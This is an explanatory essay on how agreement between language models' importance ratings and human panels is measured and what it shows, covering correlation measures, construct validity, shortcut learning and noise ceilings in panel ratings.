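# What agreement with human raters shows about machine judgments of importance

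## Machine importance ratings and how their agreement with people is measured

An importance rating is a number that represents how much an event, a memory or a piece of information matters, usually on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 10. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce these ratings, and other software uses them to choose what to show a journalist or which old conversation to bring back into a chat. To check the ratings, researchers usually ask a group of people, the panel, to rate the same items, average their answers into a panel mean for each item, and calculate how closely the model's ratings match those means. A close match is often treated as evidence that the model judges importance well. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how the match is calculated, and papers use several different methods.

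### Where models rate importance

Summarising a text requires judging what is important, because a short summary has to leave most things out. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Cascading Large Language Models for Salient Event Graph Generation*, adopt a definition from earlier work based on this idea. An event is salient, which in papers on text means nearly the same as important, if a human-written summary would be likely to include it. They have a model summarise a news article and then take the salient events from its summary, so the model never gives a numerical rating.

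*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) collected both unstated and stated judgments. The researchers had 13 models summarise clinical-trial abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts at lengths from 10 to 200 words. They then checked which questions about each document, such as what treatment a trial tested, could still be answered from the summaries. A question that can still be answered from a very short summary counts as salient to the model. Separately, they asked models and 18 experts to rate the same questions from 1 to 5. The stated ratings of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings and 0.50 with what its own summaries kept, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

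Importance ratings also come from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over a long period and keep notes as they go. The notes soon outgrow what the model can read at once. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes an influential solution from Generative Agents, a 2023 system of simulated characters, in which a model rated each memory's importance when the system stored it and the rating never changed. *AURA* (2026) uses the prompt "Rate the importance of this event 1–10". Its retrieval formula divides the answer by ten and adds it to scores for recency and relevance to the current query. Importance has the largest default weight, at 0.4, and the other two have 0.3 each. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, also has a model infer importance when it saves a memory, and combines that with similarity and recency at recall.

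The remaining examples come from stories and news. *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026) used 500 five-sentence stories. In one, Ricky is playing tennis when a serve hits him in the head, and he faints and then recovers. Five people per story each picked the most salient sentence, and the sentences were ranked by votes. GPT-4.1 scored every sentence, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ones. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) had five OpenAI models read trade articles about artificial intelligence in newsrooms, identify applications, and rate the newsworthiness of each from 1 to 5. The study compared these ratings with the mean rating that three of its authors gave to each of 75 such applications.

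### One comparison step by step

*Towards the "Digital Me"* (Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that imitates a particular person using that person's messages, profile and fitness-tracker data. When someone writes to it, the system scores every stored memory for recency, relevance and importance, and adds the scores with equal weights. It sends the 25 highest-scoring entries from the running record of memories, with ten more from the person's profile, to GPT-4o, which writes the reply. GPT-4o also rates importance from 0 to 10, using background on the person.

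To test GPT-4o's importance ratings, Coll and colleagues asked 73 people aged 18 to 70 to rate 22 example memories. The participants all received the same background briefing and were told to empathise with the person in question. GPT-4o succeeded on a memory if its rating fell within one standard deviation of the mean human rating. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of one person's rating from the mean. GPT-4o met this criterion consistently, and Coll and colleagues concluded that it can generate "authentic, empathetic assessments of memory importance".

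This is a weak test. Suppose the standard deviation for each memory is 2.5 points (an illustrative figure, not one from the paper). If the panel mean is 5, every rating from 2.5 to 7.5 passes, which is half the scale. A program that always answered 5 would pass on every memory whose panel mean lay in that range. A model can also pass while reversing the order of two memories. If their panel means are 4 and 6, a model that rates the first 6 and the second 4 passes on both, but the error would affect a retrieval system that ranks memories by score. The band also widens as people disagree more, so the test is easiest to pass where the panel offers the least guidance.

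Passing on all 22 memories could be a useful property in a model, but "human-like" is an odd name for it. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 68% of individuals fall within one standard deviation of the mean on any given memory. If the memories are also independent, a person drawn from the panel would pass on all 22 about twice in ten thousand attempts. A model that did so would resemble the panel's average but hardly any of its members.

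A stricter test was possible. The standard deviation describes how much individual ratings vary, but the uncertainty in the mean of 73 raters is only about 0.3 points (2.5 divided by the square root of 73). With a mean that precise, the informative result is how far GPT-4o's rating was from it on each memory. The score also estimates what a memory means to the person whose memory it is, whereas the 73 raters were other people imagining themselves in that person's place. The comparison is only one paragraph in a paper about a whole system, so it may be unfair to demand much more of it, but the importance score carries a third of the weight in deciding what the chatbot remembers.

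### Four measures of agreement

Most papers use one or more of four standard measures. The Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Each score is first converted to its difference from that rater's own average. The correlation is the sum of the products of the paired differences, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. The Spearman correlation, written ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the items. Absolute error is the size of the difference between two ratings, and its average over all items is the mean absolute error.

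Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters agree when they sort items into categories, such as "keep" and "discard". Two raters who each keep most things will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of items on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category, then kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). It is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

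Here are six invented events in one person's month, with invented ratings from 1 to 10. Each rating in the last column is two points higher than the rating in the column before it.

| Event | Panel mean | Model | Model plus two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent goes into hospital | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| A job offer arrives | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| A friend cancels a shared holiday | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| The car fails its inspection | 4 | 3 | 5 |
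| A neighbour moves away | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| The supermarket changes its hours | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The panel's ratings and the model's both average 5. The panel's differences from that average are 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3, and the model's are 2, 3, 1, −2, −1 and −3. The products of the paired differences add up to 26, and each set of squared differences adds up to 28, so r = 26/28, or 0.93.

The model swaps the first and second events and also the fourth and fifth, so four ranks are each wrong by one and the squared rank differences add up to 4. With n items and no ties, Spearman's ρ is 1 minus six times that sum divided by n(n² − 1), which gives 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. The absolute errors are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67.

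Now take the last column. The model's average rises from 5 to 7, but each rating's difference from the average is what it was before, so r is still 0.93. The order has not changed either, so ρ is still 0.89. The mean absolute error has tripled, from 0.67 to 2. Neither correlation can detect that the model now overrates everything. (The same goes for stretching: doubling every rating would also leave both correlations alone.)

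Whether this shift matters depends on how the ratings are used. In *AURA*'s formula, adding two points to every memory's rating adds 0.08 to every score, so the ranking of memories stays the same. But the shift can change decisions based on a fixed cut-off. Suppose a program keeps every event rated 5 or more. It keeps the same three of the six events under the panel's ratings and the model's original ratings, so kappa is 1. After the shift, it keeps five under the model's ratings. The two sets of decisions then agree on four of the six events, compared with three expected by chance, and kappa drops to 0.33.

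*MemEmo* (2026), a test of how well memory systems handle emotion, sensibly uses kappa for categories, Pearson for scores and Spearman for the ranking of the systems. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini reached "nearly 80% correlation" with human experts, which is easy to misread as agreement on 80% of items. In the invented table, the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.93 but are identical for only two of the six events. After the shift, the correlation is still 0.93, but none of the ratings are identical.

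The news study shows the same gap in real data. Hagar and colleagues found Pearson correlations between 0.23 and 0.52 for their five models, but exact matches on the rounded scale for only 14% to 46% of items, and all five models gave higher average scores than people did. The model they call o3 had the highest correlation, 0.52, but an R² of −1.24. R² is negative when a model's squared errors are larger than those from giving every item the panel's overall average. So o3's scores partly tracked which items the panel preferred, but without adjustment they were less accurate than that single average. The best straight-line correction would raise R² to the square of the correlation, about 0.27, which would still leave most of the variation in the panel's ratings unexplained.

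The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. A second model, o4-mini, had a lower correlation than o3 (0.46) but a smaller mean absolute error (0.71 against 0.79), and it came within one point of the panel on 92% of items against o3's 86%. Coming within one point is a lenient test on a scale from 1 to 5, because a rater who always answered 3 would pass it for any panel mean from 2 to 4.

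### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent ratings would be if someone repeated them under similar conditions. Validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call the construct. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable, because it shows 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on it. Every reading is wrong, but the scale would still rank a family correctly by weight, and its readings would correlate perfectly with their true weights.

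Subtracting two fixes that fault. It is harder to fix the problem of using an accurate scale to measure people's height. The readings are repeatable, and they correlate with height because taller people tend to be heavier. But they still measure weight, and subtraction can't turn them into measurements of height.

Researchers can test a model's reliability without human raters. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to having models rate properties of words, recommend presenting the same list in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, each rating probably depends on its neighbours in the list, or the range of ratings is too narrow to separate the items. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o's stated ratings correlated 0.76 with one another over five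 runs with the questions shuffled, while those of OLMo, a small open model, correlated only 0.20. What GPT-4o kept in its summaries was far more stable, at 0.98, but it correlated only 0.25 with the experts' ratings, a difference that repeating the measurement would not have revealed.

Validity is harder to establish, partly because the question applies to the human ratings too. Conde and colleagues point out that researchers who ask people how familiar a word is usually want something beyond the answers, such as a measure of word knowledge that helps predict how difficult a text will be. If the aim is only to learn what people answer, human answers are valid on their face, but a model's answers may not be. Their model ratings of familiarity had a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, and 0.9 after further training. These correlations show that models can predict the human ratings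 closely, but it would take other evidence to show that either set of ratings measures word knowledge.

### Three questions behind one correlation

Readers may think the correlation between a model's importance ratings and a panel's shows whether the model predicts the panel's ratings, could replace a rater, or judges importance well.

Agreement with human ratings most directly measures how well a model predicts them. Spearman correlation is enough if only the order matters, but absolute error is also needed if the actual values do. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), for example, had models score news articles on editorial values. Most of the five articles that the human panel rated highest also appeared in the best models' top five, and the paper concludes that the model approximates the panel's collective judgment even though individual raters vary. A model can predict ratings without much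 understanding, though. In the story study, a rule that ranks every sentence above the one before it, regardless of content, correlated 0.29 with the human rankings because salient sentences tend to come late.

Showing that a model can replace human raters also requires knowing how well people agree with each other. Sterner and colleagues collected five more annotations for each of 50 stories, and the rankings from the first five and the second five correlated 0.50. GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.52 on the full test set therefore looks like about what another five annotations per story would achieve. They also gave GPT-4.1 the human instructions and ran it ten times per story. Its choices spread over the equivalent of 1.18 equally likely sentences per story, compared with 2.03 for people, so ten runs of the model are closer to one opinion repeated than to ten opinions. This may not matter to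 someone who only wants a ranking, but it makes the model a poor substitute for people when the aim is to measure how much they differ over a story, and the model's correlation with the panel doesn't reveal this problem.

Most readers care about whether a model judges importance well, and correlation with human ratings helps least with that question. The summarisation study warns that its expert ratings are not a gold standard, since what people call important may differ from what they would put in a summary. In its medical set, physicians gave a question about a trial's significant statistical results 5.0 out of 5. The models' stated ratings came to 4.0, and their summaries, converted to the same scale, implied 2.5. The physicians may well be right, since they have to act on trials, but that reason comes from outside the ratings. A correlation takes the panel's ratings as the standard, and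 noise in those ratings limits how high even a perfect predictor could score. Inferring good judgment from agreement requires a further premise about why the panel's ratings deserve trust.

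## The argument from agreement to valid judgment

Trust in the panel is one of several premises between a high correlation and the conclusion that a model judges importance well. The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Agreement: the model's ratings correlate highly with the panel mean.
2. Tracking: the panel mean tracks importance.
3. Right reasons: the model reaches its ratings through what makes events important, not through something that merely accompanies it.
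4. Transfer: the agreement carries over to the events and uses at hand.

Therefore the model judges importance validly.

The correlation is direct evidence for agreement, on items like those in the test. It has no bearing on tracking. If the panel had misread the instructions and rated how upsetting each event was, a model that also went by upset would get the same high figure. Support for tracking has to come from knowledge about the panel, such as the fact that physicians have to act on clinical trials. (It also presupposes that importance is something a panel can get wrong, which is open to dispute.)

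The correlation is some indirect evidence that the model rates events for the right reasons. A rater with poor reasons will usually get some events wrong, so agreement with people across a wide range of events makes poor reasons less likely. Whether the agreement extends to new events depends partly on how closely they resemble the tested ones. It also depends on the model's reasons, because a model that responds to what makes events important should keep doing so when the events change. How the ratings are used matters too, since a constant error that leaves the ranking intact can still spoil decisions based on a fixed cut-off.

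### What two correlations imply about a third

It is tempting to chain agreement and tracking together: the model goes with the panel, the panel goes with importance, so the model goes with importance. Correlations chain only loosely. Let a be the correlation between model and panel, and b the correlation between panel and importance, supposing for now that every event has a true importance. The correlation between model and importance then lies between

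ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

We can see why by putting all three sets of numbers on a common scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's rating of an event is then *a* times the panel's rating, plus a leftover that is uncorrelated with the panel's rating and has a standard deviation of √(1 − *a*²). Importance is *b* times the panel's rating, plus its own uncorrelated leftover with a standard deviation of √(1 − *b*²). Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over events gives the correlation between the model's ratings and importance, which is *ab* plus the correlation between the leftovers times √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). The values of *a* and *b* don't determine the correlation between the leftovers, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

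If a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, values that would please most researchers, then ab is 0.56 and the square root is 0.43. The correlation between the model's judgments and importance can therefore be anything from 0.13 to 0.99.

The leftovers are the model's departures from the panel and what the panel misses about importance. At 0.99, the model departs from the panel just where the panel is wrong, and in the right direction. At 0.13, its departures make the panel's errors worse. If the departures are unrelated to the panel's errors, the result is 0.56, which is a sensible guess when nothing else is known. The extremes are unlikely, but the two correlations don't rule them out.

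In the summarisation study, GPT-4o's stated ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings. If the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with importance (an assumed figure), the model's correlation with importance could lie anywhere from −0.23 to 0.98, so it could even be negative. Raising the model's agreement with the experts to 0.95 would narrow the range at both ends, to between 0.44 and 0.89. With perfect agreement, the model's correlation with importance would be exactly 0.7, because the model would reproduce the experts' ratings, including their mistakes. A developer who trains a model for ever closer agreement is therefore also giving up the chance of a model that judges better than the experts.

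In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made a similar point in words. They argued that evidence for an older test can safely be applied to a new test that predicts its scores only if the two correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variation of its own. Some of their colleagues had proposed that predicting the older test's scores was enough.

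### A rater that counts deaths

A hypothetical rater scores events by death toll alone. It gives 1 to an event with no deaths, 3 to an event with ten, and two more points for each further tenfold increase. The events and panel means below are invented.

| Event | Deaths | Death-toll rater | Panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coach crashes | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| A factory burns down | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| A river floods a city | 1,000 | 7 | 8 |
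| An earthquake hits a region | 10,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Two nuclear powers sign a treaty | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Scientists discover a cheap malaria cure | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The rater's correlation with the panel is 0.98 on the four disasters but 0.16 on all six events. A researcher who tested the rater only on disasters would find excellent agreement, and the panel's ratings might well track importance. The rater would still be useless for treaties and discoveries.

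Deaths are a large part of what makes an earthquake important, but a rater that goes only by deaths leaves out the other things people consider. A rater that goes by the length of the news report has a different fault, because length tends to accompany importance but isn't part of it. This rater could go wrong even among disasters, for example if a flood in a remote region got only two paragraphs. Either rater could still agree closely with human raters if its criterion happened to track importance in the test set.

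Changing the events can expose the fault. Suppose a stampede at the treaty ceremony kills ten people. The death-toll rater raises its score for the event from 1 to 3, the same as the coach crash, and it would still give a 3 if the leaders had signed nothing. No current language model is this crude, but a model could rely on a mixture of cues that works for nearly everything in a test set, and that fault would be much harder to spot.

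### *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, applies this worry to text coding, in which a person or a model decides whether a text expresses some construct, such as moral concern about authority. It is a position paper with no original data and relies on other people's studies for evidence. Pita argues that agreement with human coders shows that a model is reliable but not that it is valid, because the model may have used a shortcut, meaning a feature of the wording that correlates with the construct but does not meet the theory's criteria for it.

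In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In ordinary examples, when two sentences share most of their words, one usually does follow from the other. They then wrote examples in which that rule gives the wrong answer. The models scored below 10% on these, where guessing would have scored 50% and expert annotators scored 97%. The models were small and the task was simple, so the study is better evidence that a model can score well by using a shortcut than that today's models do so.

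A study of speed dates by Matz and colleagues bears more directly on the tracking premise, because the researchers could check ratings against whether each couple had exchanged contact details. ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts and scored romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both took negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. Pita concludes that a shared folk theory produced the agreement, but notes that this was a single study and that it tested prediction rather than coding.

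Shortcuts can also produce false findings. Ashwin and colleagues had four models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using nineteen codes. For ten of the codes, the best model's errors correlated with who was speaking. Its errors on low educational ambition differed between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, by enough to reverse the sign of a real relationship. A conventional model trained on the same human codes had this problem with only one code, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain it.

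A model's judgments also depend on the wording of the prompt. In one case, a model found authority in a set of texts 96% more often than people did. With worked examples added to the prompt, it found authority in the same texts 38% less often than people did. This is a concern for importance ratings because a prompt like *AURA*'s names the construct but leaves the model to fill in its meaning.

To explain what is missing, Pita imagines a robot and a boy who find an inscription in a cave. It mentions a last breath and a stone that closed behind three walkers, and the robot takes it for a warning. The boy has learned that a warning turns readers away from the dead, whereas a consecration keeps the dead present. This inscription tells readers to follow the names of the dead, so it is a consecration. The robot relied entirely on words about death. It could agree with the boy about most inscriptions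 without ever checking what separates the two kinds, much as the death-toll rater agrees with people about earthquakes.

Pita's remedy, grain calibration, splits the construct into yes-or-no questions taken from its theory. For moral concern about care, the questions would be whether the text mentions suffering, whether the welfare of a being that can feel is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. The model must quote the words that support each answer. A stated rule then combines the answers, and the researcher checks how much each one affects the result. If one question alone determines the result, or a question that the theory treats as essential has no effect, the researcher revises the questions and repeats the process. Pita concedes that this can't correct a mistaken theory, which would give a valid measure of the wrong construct.

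A month later, Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tested the method on AMALIA, a small model that Portugal built with public money. The texts were 748 Reddit comments translated into Portuguese. Human annotators had coded exactly half of the originals as expressing moral concern about authority. Each model coded every comment twice, once with a single prompt containing the whole codebook, and once by answering separate questions, with a fixed rule combining the answers. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model catches more of the comments that people coded positive and codes fewer of the others positive. The recovery gap is the difference between a model's two scores.

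| Model and language of the prompt | Single prompt | Separate questions | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

Before the main run, Pita registered the prediction that both of AMALIA's gaps would be at least 0.10. On the 448 comments reserved for this test, they were 0.358 and 0.436, with confidence intervals well above zero. Among the models compared, Llama agreed best with people, but GPT-OSS had by far the smallest gap, so ranking the models by agreement would have hidden the difference the method is meant to find.

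The result is weaker than it looks. A coder that said yes to every comment would score 0.667 here, because half the comments are positive. AMALIA's 0.711 is not far above that and its 0.654 is below it, so there was little good agreement to explain. AMALIA's gap may also reflect trouble with the separate questions. With Portuguese instructions, the model said that only 17.9% of the test comments referred to an authority or the social order. A model that does badly on this narrow question might still respond to authority when given the whole codebook. Pita has other evidence of shortcuts. Of 46 comments that AMALIA coded positive although every human coder had said no, it seemed to code 36 from cues such as general moral outrage. But the auditors who judged this were language models, and they agreed on only 63% of cases before a third reading settled the rest.

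A small gap proves even less. Pita states that it shows a model can measure the construct when someone spells it out, but not that the single prompt works that way. Two methods can also have equal F1 scores while being right about different comments. The prompts had already been revised in seven rounds against the human codes for the English originals, which may have helped GPT-OSS on the translations.

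Researchers could test judgments of importance in a similar way. They could have a model estimate how many people an event affects, how badly, for how long, and whether anyone can undo it, then compare the combined answers with the model's overall rating. The death-toll rater's overall rating would depend on only one of those answers. Agreeing on the questions would be harder, because importance has no codebook like the one for moral concern about authority.

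### What construct validity requires

Pita's demand for right reasons comes from an older debate among psychologists about construct validity, or what makes a test a measure of a quality that can't be observed directly. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of construct validity and favours the oldest, by Cronbach and Meehl.

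Cronbach and Meehl were writing about cases in which no available outcome fully captures the quality of interest, and importance is surely such a quality. In their example, a psychologist uses psychiatrists' ratings to check whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are "compulsively rigid". One psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, but counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, the proper conclusion is that they assess some common factor. Treating the psychiatrist's ratings as the standard would be justified only if someone had already shown that they measure rigidity very well, and treating a panel's ratings as the standard for importance would require the same kind of evidence.

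They required a nomological network, which is a set of stated laws connecting the construct to other constructs and to observable things. A measure gains support when it correlates with the things the network links to the construct, and also when it does not correlate with things that the network treats as separate. They describe a test that correlates with several signs of anxiety but hardly at all with social class or career aims, so it is fairly safe to reject the idea that the test measures academic ambition.

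For an importance rating, the network might include the predictions that people change their plans after highly rated events and still bring them up a year later, and that importance is unrelated to the length of the description. If the ratings nevertheless had a correlation of 0.40 with length, at least 16% of their reliable variation (0.40 squared) would be irrelevant to importance, by the arithmetic that Cronbach and Meehl applied to a test of creativity. They added that a network has to be shared. If one editor calls an event important when it affects many lives and another when it shifts political power, evidence that convinces the first may not convince the second.

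Samuel Messick developed, and Michael Kane refined, an account of validity that focuses on the conclusions people draw from a score. As Freiesleben describes it, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to its interpretation and use, and Messick also included the ethical consequences of using the score. An importance rating would then need a separate case for validity for each use. Evidence about the quality of replies might be enough if the rating is used to choose which memory a chatbot brings up, but if it is used to filter out news tips before a reporter sees them, someone would have to find out what the reporter missed. Pita uses the standard that Messick called the substantive aspect of validity, which requires evidence that the process behind a score is the one the theory describes. Freiesleben objects that the account spreads validity over so many considerations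 that it gives little help in saying what the construct is. Kane accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a network.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On this view, even strong correlations are not sufficient for validity. An importance rating would be valid only if importance were a real attribute of events and differences in it caused differences in the rating. The second condition could be tested by rewriting descriptions so that an event matters more or less while the deaths, length and tone stay the same, and checking whether the rating changes. The death-toll rater would fail this test, since it would give every version of an event the same rating.

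If a discovery is important because of what it leads to over fifty years, those consequences can't have caused a rating made on the day it was announced. To apply the causal account to such events, a defender would have to say that something already present, such as the range of problems the discovery could solve, causes both the later consequences and the rating. That seems workable, but the attribute being measured is then closer to an event's promise than to its eventual importance.

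Freiesleben rejects the causal account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. That objection doesn't carry over directly to importance, which, if it exists, belongs to the events and exists regardless of what goes on inside a model. The objection does apply to the further claim that a model has a general capacity for judging importance. People who say that a model "understands what matters" usually mean something like this, and they would need to show that the model's importance ratings fit with its other abilities, in addition to agreeing with a panel's ratings.

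### The best case for the inference

A defender of agreement can argue that, although it isn't proof, it rules out many other explanations. Adding a treaty and a discovery to the test lowered the death-toll rater's score from 0.98 to 0.16. A test with elections, court rulings, bankruptcies, inventions and family news would also catch raters that relied on length or gloomy wording, and a model could not have memorised the answers if the events were more recent than its training data. A crude shortcut that passed such a test would have to match human judgment nearly everywhere, so it would be fair to question whether it was a shortcut at all. The argument does depend on choosing events that separate the suspected cues, and a large test set is not always varied enough to do that.

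There is also some evidence that models and experts find the same texts difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by how much language models disagreed about them. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Agreement among the study's own human coders fell in much the same way, while crowd workers' agreement was fairly low on both sets of texts. This pattern would be expected if models and experts relied on the same cues and those cues were sometimes missing or unclear, whereas a model using some cue of its own would have no particular reason to become uncertain where experts do. But the speed-date study shows that people and models can share a misleading cue, so the finding is stronger evidence that models judge as experts do than that their judgments are valid.

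The defender's other point is that if human ratings are accepted for their consistency and the raters' reputation, demanding more of a model can look like a double standard. People trust a news editor's sense of a story without asking for a nomological network, and researchers are often no stricter with their panels. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out that validating a model by its correlation with people assumes that the human ratings are already valid. They examined the evaluation of machine-written text and found little agreement on what human judgment is or how to collect it. Psychology has a similar problem. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown because few researchers have tested it as Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

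The comparison is less fair where mistakes have serious consequences. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) write that good practice in standardised testing is to train human essay markers on annotated examples, check that they qualify before they start, and monitor their accuracy while they work. The researchers call for more evidence when generative AI does the scoring, partly because it is so hard to explain how a model arrived at a score.

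Even without such checks, we have background evidence about a human rater that we lack about a model. The editor has seen stories grow or fade over many years, and her colleagues know what she tends to get wrong. They can also ask for her reasons. Those reasons may not fully explain her judgment, but they commit her to treating similar cases the same way. The double standard is therefore partly justified, though this defence would be hard to extend to anonymous raters who spend a few seconds on each item.

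Agreement can also be useful as initial evidence. Early intelligence tests were first accepted because they matched teachers' judgments, as Cronbach and Meehl recall, and early thermometers because they matched people's sense of hot and cold. Later evidence made both more trustworthy than the judgments that had first supported them. An importance model could also become more trustworthy than the panel it was first compared with, but the evidence would have to come from cases where the two disagree. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) uses a design of this kind for coding educational data, in which an independent expert judges the competing human and model codes without knowing which is which.

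A high correlation on varied, fresh events shows that the model can predict how this panel, or a similar one, would order similar events. It rules out raters relying on cues that diverged from human judgment in the test events. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, it also shows that the model and the panel assess some common factor, but it doesn't identify that factor. A conclusion about importance itself also requires an estimate of how strongly the panel's ratings correlate with importance, and even a generous estimate may not be enough. If that correlation is 0.7, the model's correlation with the panel must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the model's ratings correlate positively with importance.

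## Noisy human ratings and the highest correlation a model can reach

If the same people rated the same events again next month, some of their answers would change. Ratings from a new panel of similar people would differ a little more. No model can predict this variation, so even a model that exactly predicted the average rating such people would give each event would have a correlation below 1 with any particular panel's ratings. That correlation is called the correlation ceiling. A result of 0.60 is excellent if the ceiling is 0.65 but mediocre if it is 0.95.

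### Shared signal and independent noise

The simplest derivation treats each rating as a shared signal plus noise. The shared signal is the average rating that an unlimited number of similar raters would give the event. Noise is whatever makes one person's rating differ from that average, such as a passing mood or a careless reading. The derivation assumes that each person's noise is unrelated to anyone else's and equally large for everyone.

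Let S be the variance of the signal across events and N the variance of the noise (variance is the square of the standard deviation). One person's ratings then have a variance of S + N. Two people have only the signal in common, so the correlation between them is

r = S/(S + N).

If two raters correlate at 0.30, the signal accounts for 30% of the variance in each person's ratings and noise for the other 70%.

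Averaging k raters leaves the signal alone but divides the noise variance by k, because independent errors partly cancel out. The reliability of the panel mean is the share of its variance that comes from the signal:

R = S/(S + N/k) = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. R is also the expected correlation between this panel's means and those of a second panel of the same size.

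A perfect predictor gives each event a score equal to its signal. Its correlation with the panel mean is S divided by the square root of S × (S + N/k), which simplifies to √R. This ceiling is higher than the reliability, R, because a perfect predictor has no noise, unlike a second panel.

If five raters correlate with one another at 0.30, the reliability of their mean is 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, and the highest correlation a model can reach with that mean is √0.68, or 0.83. A perfect predictor would correlate with a single rater at only √0.30, or 0.55. If we compare one rater with the mean of the other four, both contain noise. The mean of four has a reliability of 0.63, so the expected correlation is √(0.30 × 0.63), or about 0.44.

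Noise in the panel shrinks every model's correlation by the same factor, √R, so dividing by √R undoes the shrinkage. This is the correction for attenuation. A model with a correlation of 0.60 with the panel mean corrects to 0.60/0.83, or 0.73, which estimates its correlation with the mean of an unlimited panel. (The full correction also divides by the square root of the model's own reliability. That estimates how well the model would do after averaging many runs, so it is the wrong figure for software that asks for one rating and uses it.)

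The table follows this model as the panel grows, with raters who always correlate at 0.30.

| Raters per event | Reliability of the mean | Ceiling | The model's expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The model is the same in every row, but a paper with 20 raters per event would report a correlation of 0.69 and a paper with three would report 0.54. Comparing raw correlations between papers with different numbers of raters is therefore risky.

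Corrected figures can also be wrong, because they depend on an estimate of r. The model's 0.60 would correct to 0.88 if the true correlation among the five raters were 0.15, and to 0.67 if it were 0.45. When a small sample gives too low an estimate of r, the corrected figure can exceed 1.

In the story study by Sterner and colleagues, two sets of five annotations had a correlation of 0.50, so the highest correlation a model could reach was roughly 0.71. GPT-4.1's correlation was well below that, at 0.52.

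### Estimating the ceiling from one set of ratings

In real data, some events get more ratings than others, and people disagree more about some events. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) accounts for both when estimating the highest correlation a model can reach. The estimate is called ρ-Perfect, although the correlation is Pearson's.

The derivation defines the perfect predictor as the one with the smallest expected squared error, which gives each item its expected rating. The correlation between that predictor and the panel means is the square root of the ratio of the variance of the expected ratings to the variance of the panel means. The variance of the panel means can be calculated directly, but the expected ratings are not observed. Since the variance of the panel means is the sum of the variance of the expected ratings and the average noise variance in the means, subtracting the noise variance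 gives the variance of the expected ratings.

Suppose an item has m ratings with a sample variance of s². The noise variance of its mean is then s²/m. If V is the variance of the panel means and E is the average of s²/m over all items, then

ρ-Perfect = √((V − E)/V).

In the five-rater example, if one person's ratings have a variance of 1, V is 0.44 and E is 0.14. The formula gives √(0.30/0.44), or 0.83, as before. This formula has an advantage when s² and m vary from item to item, because E averages the noise across items.

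The estimate assumes that raters' errors on a given item are uncorrelated. Cumlin also recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

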